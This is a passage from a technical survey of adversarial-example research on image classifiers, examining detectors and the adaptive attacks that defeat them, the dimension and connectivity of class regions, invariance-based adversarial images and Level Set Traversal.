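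Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial CIFAR-10 images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images from another class. The detector by Roth and colleagues caught 17% of them with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources. When Tramèr and colleagues also accounted for the noise in making the images, detection fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate. Roth and colleagues had evaluated their detector against an attack that accounted for noise but left the images' unusual confidence in place.

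Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had reached a similar result independently. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, the test caught at most 2.2% of their adversarial images, but up to 99.9% of those from a standard attack. They trained a new detector on the evading images, and it caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% of new images made to evade it. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught only 2.9%.

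Another detector, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019, accepted an image only if its predictions stayed nearly the same under noise and a standard attack could change its label in a few steps. They reasoned that an adversarial image could resist noise only by moving far from the decision boundary, where the second check would catch it. But ordinary photographs can resist noise while lying close to a boundary, and Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial images that do the same. These images cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of them.

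Each detector measured a real difference between ordinary images and the images from certain attacks. The mistake was to treat those images as a sample of the whole adversarial region. An attack returns the images its objective favours, such as the closest or the most confident, and these can be unusual within the region. Researchers also searched for the images that evaded detection, so those are no more representative. They prove that the region contains images with ordinary scores and stability under noise, but they don't show how common such images are.

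The evidence also comes mainly from classifiers without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to give an image the scores of another class on an adversarially trained classifier, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on such classifiers.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined in 2020, although nearly all had already been tested against attacks designed for them. They concluded that each defence needs its own attack that targets its weakest part, and that a fixed set of standard attacks is only a preliminary check. Recent work with region measurements varies in how well it meets this standard.

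Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measured the dimension of a set of gradients, taken with respect to the network's weights instead of its input. They expected adversarial images to give a lower dimension than ordinary ones. This is the opposite of the result for LID but doesn't contradict it, because the two methods measure dimension in different spaces. They report detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 against attacks including Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Neither was designed to evade this detector. The method also uses each image's true label to compute its gradient. Participants in shared training can supply that label, but it is not available for a new photograph that a classifier has to label.

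Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, applied LID and three other distance-based scores to models that combine images and text, such as CLIP. Two of them had worked on the 2018 LID paper. They argue that attacks increase an image's expected distance from random clean images, because these models concentrate ordinary images along a few directions. They report reliable detection, including against adaptive attacks, so their evaluation addresses the main criticism of the earlier work. Their theoretical argument offers limited protection because it concerns the average attacked image, and an attacker can look for exceptions.

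*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) treats LID as an established method and tests its own detector on images from five existing attacks, one of which uses a diffusion model. Other papers apply LID beyond images. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) compares adversarial and harmless changes to speech at matched noise levels, which controls for the size of the change. In *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), scores for single words failed to separate adversarial text prompts from ordinary ones, while scores for whole prompts averaged 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for ordinary ones. This gap is promising, but LID also separated the first adversarial images almost perfectly before anyone changed the attack's confidence.

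## Measuring the dimension of everything a network assigns to a class

Noise tests, counts of perpendicular directions and region-based detectors all examine the surroundings of one image. Researchers have also studied the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, called a *superlevel set*. For "cat", this set includes most photographs of cats, along with adversarial and fooling images that the network labels "cat". Two groups have estimated the dimension of such sets, and both found that for ordinary networks it is almost as high as the dimension of image space.

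Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this high dimension is why adversarial images exist. Their results show that the class regions of ordinary networks come close to almost any image. But the dimensions they report for these networks are about what the same measurement would give for pure static, and nobody has tested whether lowering the dimension makes a network more robust.

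### Random slices of image space

In a three-dimensional room, a random line and a random plane usually meet, while two random lines usually miss each other. In general, flat subspaces with dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space meet if a + b is at least D. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used this rule to measure class regions. If a random slice needs d dimensions before it reliably hits a region, the region's dimension is about D − d. Their method works as follows:

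1. Pick a training image X₀ from another class and d random perpendicular directions. Together they define a flat slice through X₀.
2. Use gradient descent to search the slice for the image with the highest confidence in the target class.
3. Repeat this ten times with new images and directions, then do the same for other values of d.
4. Fit a curve to the confidences and find d*, the slice dimension at which they reach 50%.

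The estimated dimension is D − d*. A class region isn't flat, so Fort and colleagues needed a definition of dimension that also covers irregular sets. They projected the region onto a unit sphere around X₀, which gives a set S, and used its *Gaussian width*:

w(S) = E[ max over x ∈ S of g·x ]

Here g is a random Gaussian vector, so w(S) measures how far the set extends in a typical direction. Yehoram Gordon proved that a random d-dimensional slice through X₀ will probably miss the region if w(S)² is well below D − d. The squared width therefore serves as the region's effective dimension, and for an n-dimensional subspace it is about n.

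The strict mathematical dimension would be useless here because it equals D for every network and class. A network's confidence varies continuously with the pixel values, so any image above the threshold is surrounded by a small D-dimensional ball of images that are also above it.

The squared width instead depends on how large the region looks from X₀. For a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance R from X₀, the squared width is about D(r/R)². A ball in CIFAR-10's image space has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, but if its radius is a tenth of the distance from its centre to X₀, its effective dimension is about 31.

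For a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the estimate was above 3,000 for all ten classes, so slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find each class. Retraining the network from different random weights gave similar results. The search could move any distance within a slice, so some of the images it found may have pixel values outside the valid range.

### What raises and lowers the estimate

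The dimension rose with the network's width and with the size of its training set, which Fort and colleagues varied from 250 images to all 50,000. During training, the dimension fell at an intermediate stage and rose again towards the end. Networks trained on shuffled labels had lower-dimensional regions than networks trained on the correct ones.

Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks also lowered the dimension. For small ensembles, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. We would expect this if a slice had to hit a separate, randomly oriented region for each network at the same time.

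Fort and colleagues then compared WideResNets of eleven widths, each trained from 15 random starts. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions lost less accuracy when the test images contained Gaussian noise or any of 15 common corruptions. Apart from ensembles, better networks had higher-dimensional class regions.

### Perceptual manifolds

Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers, but the 2026 paper uses a different method and doesn't cite the earlier one. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's *perceptual manifold* for class c as

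PM = { x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the network's confidence in class c. To sample from this set, they start with an image whose values are all uniformly random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the confidence, clipping it to the pixel range after each step, and stop when the confidence passes 0.9. They generated up to a million samples and estimated the dimension in two ways.

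The *participation ratio* measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, then

PR = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

The participation ratio is 10 when the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the others, and D when it is equal in all D directions. Directions with very little variance barely affect the ratio, so it can be much lower than the strict dimension.

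The *two-nearest-neighbour* estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) showed that if the samples are spread evenly at this scale in d dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the samples in two dimensions, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The method finds the d that best fits the observed ratios. Like local intrinsic dimensionality, it uses distances to neighbours, but here the neighbours are other samples from the same region.

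High dimensions are hard to estimate from nearest neighbours because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) added 2,560 dimensions of uniform noise to CIFAR-10, and a related neighbour-based method estimated only 136 to 197. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their two-nearest-neighbour estimates for networks as lower bounds.

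### Dimensions of network regions and photographs

The table compares the regions of ordinary networks with photographs of the same classes:

| Network and images | Pixel values | PR, network | PR, photographs | Two-neighbour, network | Two-neighbour, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
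| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

The ImageNet experiment used nine classes and a confidence threshold of 0.8. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues included every image whose cosine similarity to a caption was at least 0.6, about twice what a matching photograph usually scores. White noise scores about 0.25. A caption made of random letters gave about the same dimension as meaningful captions, and the samples for every caption looked like noise.

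Pope and colleagues also found low dimensions for photographs, estimating 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. However, the 2022 paper gives a participation ratio of about 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, compared with about 10 in the 2026 paper. The higher figure can't be right if both papers use the formula above. Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance within a class, which would make the participation ratio at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

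Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, most from RobustBench. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. They found a similar trend on ImageNet.

A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. They included a horse, a dog and a deer from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, whose participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples shown were recognisable.

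### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with nearly as many dimensions as image space fills so much of it that every image must be close to the region. An attacker can then move a dog photograph into the "cat" region with a small change. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in the box. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is

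E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. To see where this comes from, note that the squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so each of these contributes 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers about R of that distance.

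In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. With these axes, the formula gives about 11 at full dimension. It treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, which does not account for the surface being closer to the centre along the short axes.

The model shows how dimension can affect distance, but it doesn't explain why adversarial changes are so small. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.5. An ellipsoid with 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, large enough to make the second term zero, would still have an expected squared distance of 12/6 = 2. That is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, nearly three times the limit.

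In the model, distance depends on size as well as dimension. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the first term is zero and the distance depends only on R. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone can't predict distance.

### What pure static would score

The samples start as uniform noise, which varies equally in every direction and so has a participation ratio of D. If the search barely changes the samples, their participation ratio will stay close to D, whatever the shape of the region.

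With a finite number of samples, even pure noise scores slightly below D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, analysed this bias and proposed a corrected estimator. For N images of pure noise, the uncorrected estimate satisfies

1/PR ≈ 1/N + 1/D

A million static images would therefore score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's, nearly matching the scores reported for the two ordinary classifiers, about 3,060 and over 130,000. CLIP's score of over 135,000 on large images is slightly higher than a million independent static images should give, so it may be based on more samples.

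The other estimate has the same problem. At ImageNet's size, squared distances between one static image and the others average about 25,000, with a standard deviation of about 71, so the two nearest images out of a million are almost equally far from it. A rough calculation gives a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of about 3,400 for static of this size and about 460 for static of CIFAR-10's size. The reported lower bounds were 3,450 for CLIP on large images and 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

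Salvatore and colleagues also examined the samples' covariance and spatial frequencies. For ordinary networks, the covariance eigenvalues cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 for uniform static, and the frequency spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. They interpret this as evidence that the region extends about equally in all directions. But samples that had hardly moved from their starting points would give the same results.

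In another check, they started the search from photographs of other classes and looked for images that the networks labelled "truck". The distances were strongly correlated with those from static and slightly shorter. This supports using static to compare how far networks' regions are from ordinary images, but they didn't report the dimension of the new samples. For an ordinary network, samples that stay close to photographs would probably have a participation ratio near 10, as the photographs do. The estimate for the same region could therefore be about 10 or about 3,060, depending on where the search starts.

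The images found also depend on the search method. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) also used gradients to make images that match a caption according to CLIP, but it optimised components at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 together and applied random shifts and noise during the search. This produced recognisable volcanoes and city scenes, with frequency spectra like those of photographs. It is not clear how many would pass the 0.6 threshold, but a search that produces static doesn't show that a caption's region contains only static.

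The experiments show that a short search from almost any static image can reach every class of an ordinary network. The 2022 slices support this, since they also reached every class easily and the estimate from them doesn't depend on how the samples vary.

### Closeness and volume

Salvatore and colleagues go further and conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They reason that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But they didn't measure volume, and a region can come close to every image while filling very little of image space, for example if it consists of thin threads running throughout that space.

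A network can't assign an image over 90% confidence in two classes at once, so the regions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes don't overlap. On average, each region can fill at most a tenth of the box, however high its dimension is.

The comparison with people has a similar problem, because photographs are only a small part of what people recognise. People would still see dogs if each dog photograph were shrunk to a tenth of the area of an ImageNet image and surrounded with fresh static. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and the same variance per pixel as the static, the new images would have a participation ratio of about 2,000. The set of images that people recognise as dogs also has full dimension in the strict sense, because changing each pixel slightly doesn't affect what they see. The gap between people and networks is probably real, but comparing photographs with samples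 grown from static exaggerates it.

### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

Salvatore and colleagues tested the predictions that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions and that lower-dimensional regions are further from random images. Both held across the 18 networks. However, the method partly produces the second result, because the distances and dimensions come from the same searches. If a search ends close to its starting point, the distance is small and the sample keeps most of the noise that makes the participation ratio high. A longer search can replace more of that noise with patterns that several samples share.

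This also suggests that robustness could cause the lower dimension rather than result from it. Adversarial training makes a network's confidence change more slowly as an image changes, so the search has to alter a static image much more before the confidence passes 0.9.

The fixed threshold adds to this effect. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically assign 60 to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) also found that robust networks tend to be less overconfident. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually high-confidence images for a robust network but fairly typical ones for an ordinary network. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

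Some results suggest that low dimension and robustness don't always occur together. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, only slightly below the value for static, so substantial robustness doesn't require low dimension in every class. In the 2022 study, networks that handled noise and corruption better had higher-dimensional regions. That study measured different kinds of robustness and dimension, so it doesn't contradict the later correlation. It also found lower dimensions in networks trained on shuffled labels, which had learned nothing useful about what the images show, so low dimension alone isn't enough to make a network's labels agree with people's.

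A causal test would change the dimension directly and measure the effect on robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower its dimension, and they differed in many other ways, including architecture and training method. The closest existing experiment is the training method of Hein and colleagues, which lowers a network's confidence around noise images. This should make it harder to reach a class from static, although their noise was smoother than uniform noise.

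On CIFAR-10, their method cut average confidence on attacked noise images from 100% to 11.2%. Average confidence on attacked photographs also fell, from 100% to 63.3%, even though the network hadn't trained on any. Confidence on attacked photographs fell to 36.9% for the house numbers in SVHN but was still 86.3% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit. These results give some support to the idea that shrinking class regions far from photographs also helps near them, but Hein and colleagues did not report robust accuracy or dimension.

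*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) combined this method with adversarial training on real images. The combination was more accurate on unaltered images than adversarial training alone and had the best ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 at the time. Researchers could train networks with each method separately and with both, then measure their dimensions from several starting points, to help show whether dimension has an effect of its own.

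## Moving between classes without changing the prediction

A classifier can fail because its output responds too little to a change in an image, as well as because it responds too much. For example, a picture of a goose can be turned into a picture of a dog while the network still predicts "goose" with the same confidence. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called such images *invariance-based adversarial images* in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An image x* is invariance-based adversarial relative to a starting image x if people label the two images differently but the network's output is the same for both. The output can be the label, the scores for all the classes or the activations of an earlier layer.

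The same mistake can count as either kind of failure, depending on which image is used for comparison. Suppose a network labels a picture of a dog "goose". Relative to a nearly identical dog photograph that the network labels correctly, a tiny change in the image has changed the prediction, while relative to a correctly labeled goose photograph, a large change has left it the same. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that without a limit on distance, both definitions lead to the same images.

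### Keeping the scores and replacing the picture

Most networks discard information as they process an image, which makes it hard to tell what they ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, in which every output corresponds to exactly one input. Its output has as many numbers as the image. On ImageNet, a thousand of them are the class scores, z_s, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%.

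They took z_s from one photograph and z_n from another, then ran the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n)

The result looked like the second photograph, but all thousand scores were exactly the same as the first photograph's. ResNet-152 isn't invertible, so they used gradient descent to match the scores approximately, and the network failed in the same way.

They attribute the failure partly to the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the label but not for using all of it. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training digits, but misclassified 73.80% of test digits without the extra pixel. A new loss, which penalised class information in z_n, cut the invertible network's error on these test digits from 57.09% to 34.73%.

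### Changing the digit inside a certified ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues added a distance limit to the definition in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Without this limit, any 8 that a classifier mistakes for a 3 would count as an invariance-based image of every correctly labelled 3.

When the size of the change is limited, robustness can cause the failure. Suppose a change of size 0.35 is enough to turn a particular 3 into a 5. A classifier that correctly labels the 3 and keeps that label under every change up to 0.4 must also label the 5 as a 3.

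To make such images, the group took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the digit to resemble that image, changing each pixel value by at most 0.4. One member of the group also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the images, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automated attack succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand edits on 88%.

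The group tested a defence proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images, its labels matched the original ones 96% of the time. They matched people's labels only 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the hand-edited digits, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees only that the defence's label stays the same, and the original label was no longer right for these images.

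A limit of 0.4 is unusually large. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every MNIST digit into the same solid grey image, so no classifier could be robust. The usual limits for colour photographs are much smaller, though Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, can reliably fool people.

They also trained MNIST networks to resist changes of various sizes. The larger the changes a network could resist, the less often it agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such images than undefended ones. But an undefended network also did badly, agreeing with people on only 51% of the successful images at a limit of 0.4. Adding rotations and shifts to the training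 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Level Set Traversal

Finding the nearest training image and aligning it took minutes per digit, and that method works only where comparing pixels makes sense. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search that needs only gradients and can start from any photograph. It moves a source image towards a target image of another class while keeping the network confident in the source's class. The search is called *Level Set Traversal* because a *level set* contains all the images with exactly the same confidence for a class.

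Let x be the current image, x_t the target and y the source's class. On ImageNet, the search works as follows:

1. Compute the difference to the target, Δx = x_t − x, and the gradient g of the loss on class y.
2. Remove the part of Δx that lies along g, which leaves Δx⊥ = Δx − (g·Δx/‖g‖²)g.
3. Add 1% of Δx⊥ to the image.
4. Move the image slightly against g to raise the confidence in y, changing each pixel value by at most 0.002.
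5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below the source's. Otherwise, repeat, up to 400 times.

For example, if an image has two pixel values, with Δx = (10, 0) and g = (3, 4), then g·Δx = 30 and ‖g‖² = 25. Step 2 therefore subtracts 1.2 × (3, 4) = (3.6, 4.8). This leaves (6.4, −4.8), which is perpendicular to g because 3 × 6.4 − 4 × 4.8 = 0.

To see why perpendicular moves preserve confidence, let p(x) be the confidence in class y. For a small move v,

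p(x + v) ≈ p(x) + ∇p(x)·v + ½vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The loss is −log p, so its gradient g points directly opposite to ∇p. If v is perpendicular to g, the middle term is zero, and only the last term, which depends on curvature, can change the confidence. That term shrinks with the square of the step, so halving a step quarters the error. Step 4 corrects what remains.

An image with 150,528 values has 150,527 mutually perpendicular directions that are also perpendicular to g, so removing one direction should barely slow the search. With no constraint, moving 1% closer at each step would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the distance after every hundred steps. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference from the target fell at almost exactly that rate, from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, so the search went nearly straight to the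 target.

Without the correction in step 4, the average final difference was 0.093 instead of 0.008, probably because confidence fell too far in many searches, which then stopped early. A correction of 0.0002 per pixel value was enough to prevent this.

### Confidence between the source and the end images

Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources and paired each with five random targets from other classes. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The adversarial training used changes of up to 4/255.

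They measured confidence in the source's class along the straight line from the source to each end image. They also measured it over triangles whose corners were the source and two of its end images. The averages were:

| Network | Largest pixel difference, end image to target | RMS difference | Confidence in source | Along lines | Over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
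| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.746 | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.116 | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.821 | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The triangle averages include the high-confidence lines that run from the source along two of the sides. Each triangle had 66 evenly spaced sample points, which fits a grid with 11 points to a side. On such a grid, 21 of the points lie on those two lines, and leaving them out lowers the average to about 0.37 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.78 for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's confidence therefore drops sharply between the lines, while the adversarially trained one stays confident over most of the triangle.

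Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks ignore more changes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adversarially trained network's end images stayed further from their targets, and a triangle's average confidence falls as its corners approach the targets. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.91 after 100 steps to 0.56 after 400. But distance doesn't explain the trained network's average of 0.83, because the ordinary network's average was already down to 0.70 after 200 steps, when its end images were still further from their targets than the trained network's final ones.

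The evidence from other networks is weaker. For DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the triangle average, though it also lowered confidence in the source photographs. On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks stayed within 0.1 of their confidence in the source over more than 99% of the triangle, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. But their end images were at least five times as far from the targets.

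Balasubramanian and colleagues judged the end images by eye and with similarity measures, without asking a panel of people to label them. The lack of human labels matters most for the adversarially trained DeiT-S, whose end images contained visible traces of the source.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) did include human judgements, for a related kind of image. Its search changed a network's representation at one layer as much as possible while preserving the response of a unit in a later layer. For adversarially trained networks, people found the images much harder to classify when the search changed deep layers, while ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network closer to human perception at the pixel level but not for more abstract features.

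### Whether the regions are star-shaped

A set is *star-shaped* if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer a "star-like" structure within each class's high-confidence region, with the source at the centre and an arm reaching towards each target. They suggest there could be as many arms as images in all the other classes.

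In the experiment, there was usually a high-confidence line from the source towards a randomly chosen target. The star shape itself is not a discovery, because any collection of straight lines from one point is star-shaped. The suggested number of arms in the star is an extrapolation, since each source had only five targets.

For the ordinary ResNet-50, an end image that looks like a dog and gets the label "goose" can also be described more simply, as an ordinary adversarial image of the dog photograph. On average, the largest difference from the target at any pixel value was 0.046, or about 12/255, which is three times the usual ImageNet limit but still hard to see. The root-mean-square difference was only about 2/255. Researchers already knew that most photographs have such images nearby for almost any wrong label, so finding one near each target isn't surprising.

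Balasubramanian and colleagues reply that standard targeted attacks don't produce the same straight paths. They used such attacks to make a model assign one photograph the class of another, then measured the model's confidence in that class along the line between the attacked photograph and the other one. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between. For the end images from Level Set Traversal, it stayed close to 1 along the whole line.

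The existence of nearby adversarial images therefore does not fully explain the arms. A likely explanation is that a standard attack only has to work at its final image, while Level Set Traversal builds up its correction along a nearly straight route from the source, so the correction also works on blends of the two pictures.

The same comparison shows that the whole region is not star-shaped around a typical photograph, because the straight line from the photograph to an image made by a standard attack leaves the region, even though both images belong to it. Many straight paths from the photograph do stay inside the region, but some parts of it can be reached only by a bent path, if at all.

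The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gives the more informative result. The most altered pixel value in its end images differed from the target's by 0.746 on average, almost 50 times the limit used in training, so a standard attack within that limit could not have found these images. They still looked much like the targets, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.057.

### Whether the regions are connected

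A region can be connected without being star-shaped, since the paths between its points may bend. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such paths in CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017; CVPR 2018). They took the midpoint between two images with the same label. If it had a different label, they moved it by the smallest change they could find that restored the original one. They then checked sample points along the straight segments joining this point to each image, and repeated the procedure on any segment that left the region.

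The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. One image in each pair was an ordinary photograph. The other was a second photograph with the same label, an adversarial image made from a photograph of another class, or random noise altered to get that label. The search always found a path between the two images that didn't change the prediction, and the paths were approximately straight.

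However, the regions are not convex. A random blend of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually did not. Fawzi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the direction from one photograph to another lies mostly outside the few directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly. This helps explain why straight paths between photographs with the same label often keep that label.

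In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) found further evidence that the regions are connected, but also a clear difference between real and adversarial images. They measured the loss along straight lines between images that GoogLeNet assigned to the same class, using 5,000 pairs of real photographs and 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial image. Between two photographs, the loss peaked at an average of 1.00 above the higher endpoint loss. Between a photograph and an adversarial image, the average rise was 5.19 and the average peak was 5.82, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.3% in the shared class.

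To get around a peak, they took the image with the highest loss on the line and lowered its loss, moving it only at right angles to the line. In one example, the largest change was 1 to 5% of the image's largest pixel value. They found a low-loss path between every pair of images they tried to connect, though paths to adversarial images needed several such bends. A very small detour can be enough to avoid a peak, which reconciles the near-zero confidence on straight lines with the nearly straight paths that Fawzi and colleagues found.

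Vrabel and colleagues also used the peaks to detect attacks. Their detector compares each image with a fixed reference photograph of the predicted class, and it identified Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 98.3%. None of the five attacks in the test tried to avoid a peak. An attacker could try to do so with Level Set Traversal, by using the reference photograph as the source and submitting an end image with a confident straight path back to it.

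The connections between regions may not depend on training. Vrabel and colleagues also found a low-loss path between two synthetic images in an untrained network, and they conjecture that such a path becomes almost certain to exist as the number of dimensions grows. They compare image space to a grid of small cubes, in which neighbouring cubes with similar outputs form paths. Their proof sketch treats the cubes' outputs as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

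*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that a network's decision regions must be connected if no layer is wider than the input or the layer before it, and if its activation function can output every real value. Most image classifiers don't meet these conditions. The first layer of ResNet-50, for example, has about 800,000 outputs, over five times the number of inputs, and its ReLU units can't output negative values.

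A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes by joining four images with the same label into a closed loop and trying to fill it with a surface of images that all keep that label. They divided the surface into patches, moved any corner with the wrong label back into the region, and subdivided the patches that still failed. All 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers, passed their test.

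As a check, they ran the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill the loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but it missed holes half that size or smaller. The surfaces for real networks also had small gaps. When they inspected two of these surfaces more closely, 6 of the 8,450 sampled images had the wrong label.

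The loops started from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether a loop through several adversarial images could be filled in the same way. Swaminathan and Akgün also allowed pixel values outside the valid range, so some of the surfaces may pass through points that aren't valid images.

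## Sampling many adversarial images and estimating how common they are

Paths and filled loops suggest that images with the same label often lie in one connected region, but they don't show how much of the space around a photograph gets a wrong label. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates this share as the probability that a network mislabels a random image near a given one. Its method can measure probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling. Other researchers have tried to collect varied sets of adversarial images, which are harder to evaluate because a varied set can still miss most of the mislabeled region.

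### A rare error as a chain of common events

Let c be the label of the original image and zᵢ(x) the network's score for class i at a nearby image x. Webb and colleagues define

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of zᵢ(x) − z_c(x)

so s is negative when the network keeps the original label and zero or more when another class catches up. If X is a random image from an ℓ∞ ball around the original, the share of the ball with a wrong label is P(s(X) ≥ 0).

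One could draw images at random and count the errors, but errors are often too rare for this. The solution is *multi-level splitting*, a technique that dates from a 1951 study of particles passing through barriers. It places intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 between typical scores and an error, and uses the fact that an image can reach a high level only if it also reaches every lower one:

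P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1})

Each factor is the chance of reaching the next level from the current one, which is large enough to estimate from a moderate sample. The algorithm chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw 10,000 random images from the ball and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of them reach, or at 0 if that score is positive.
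3. Discard the images below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
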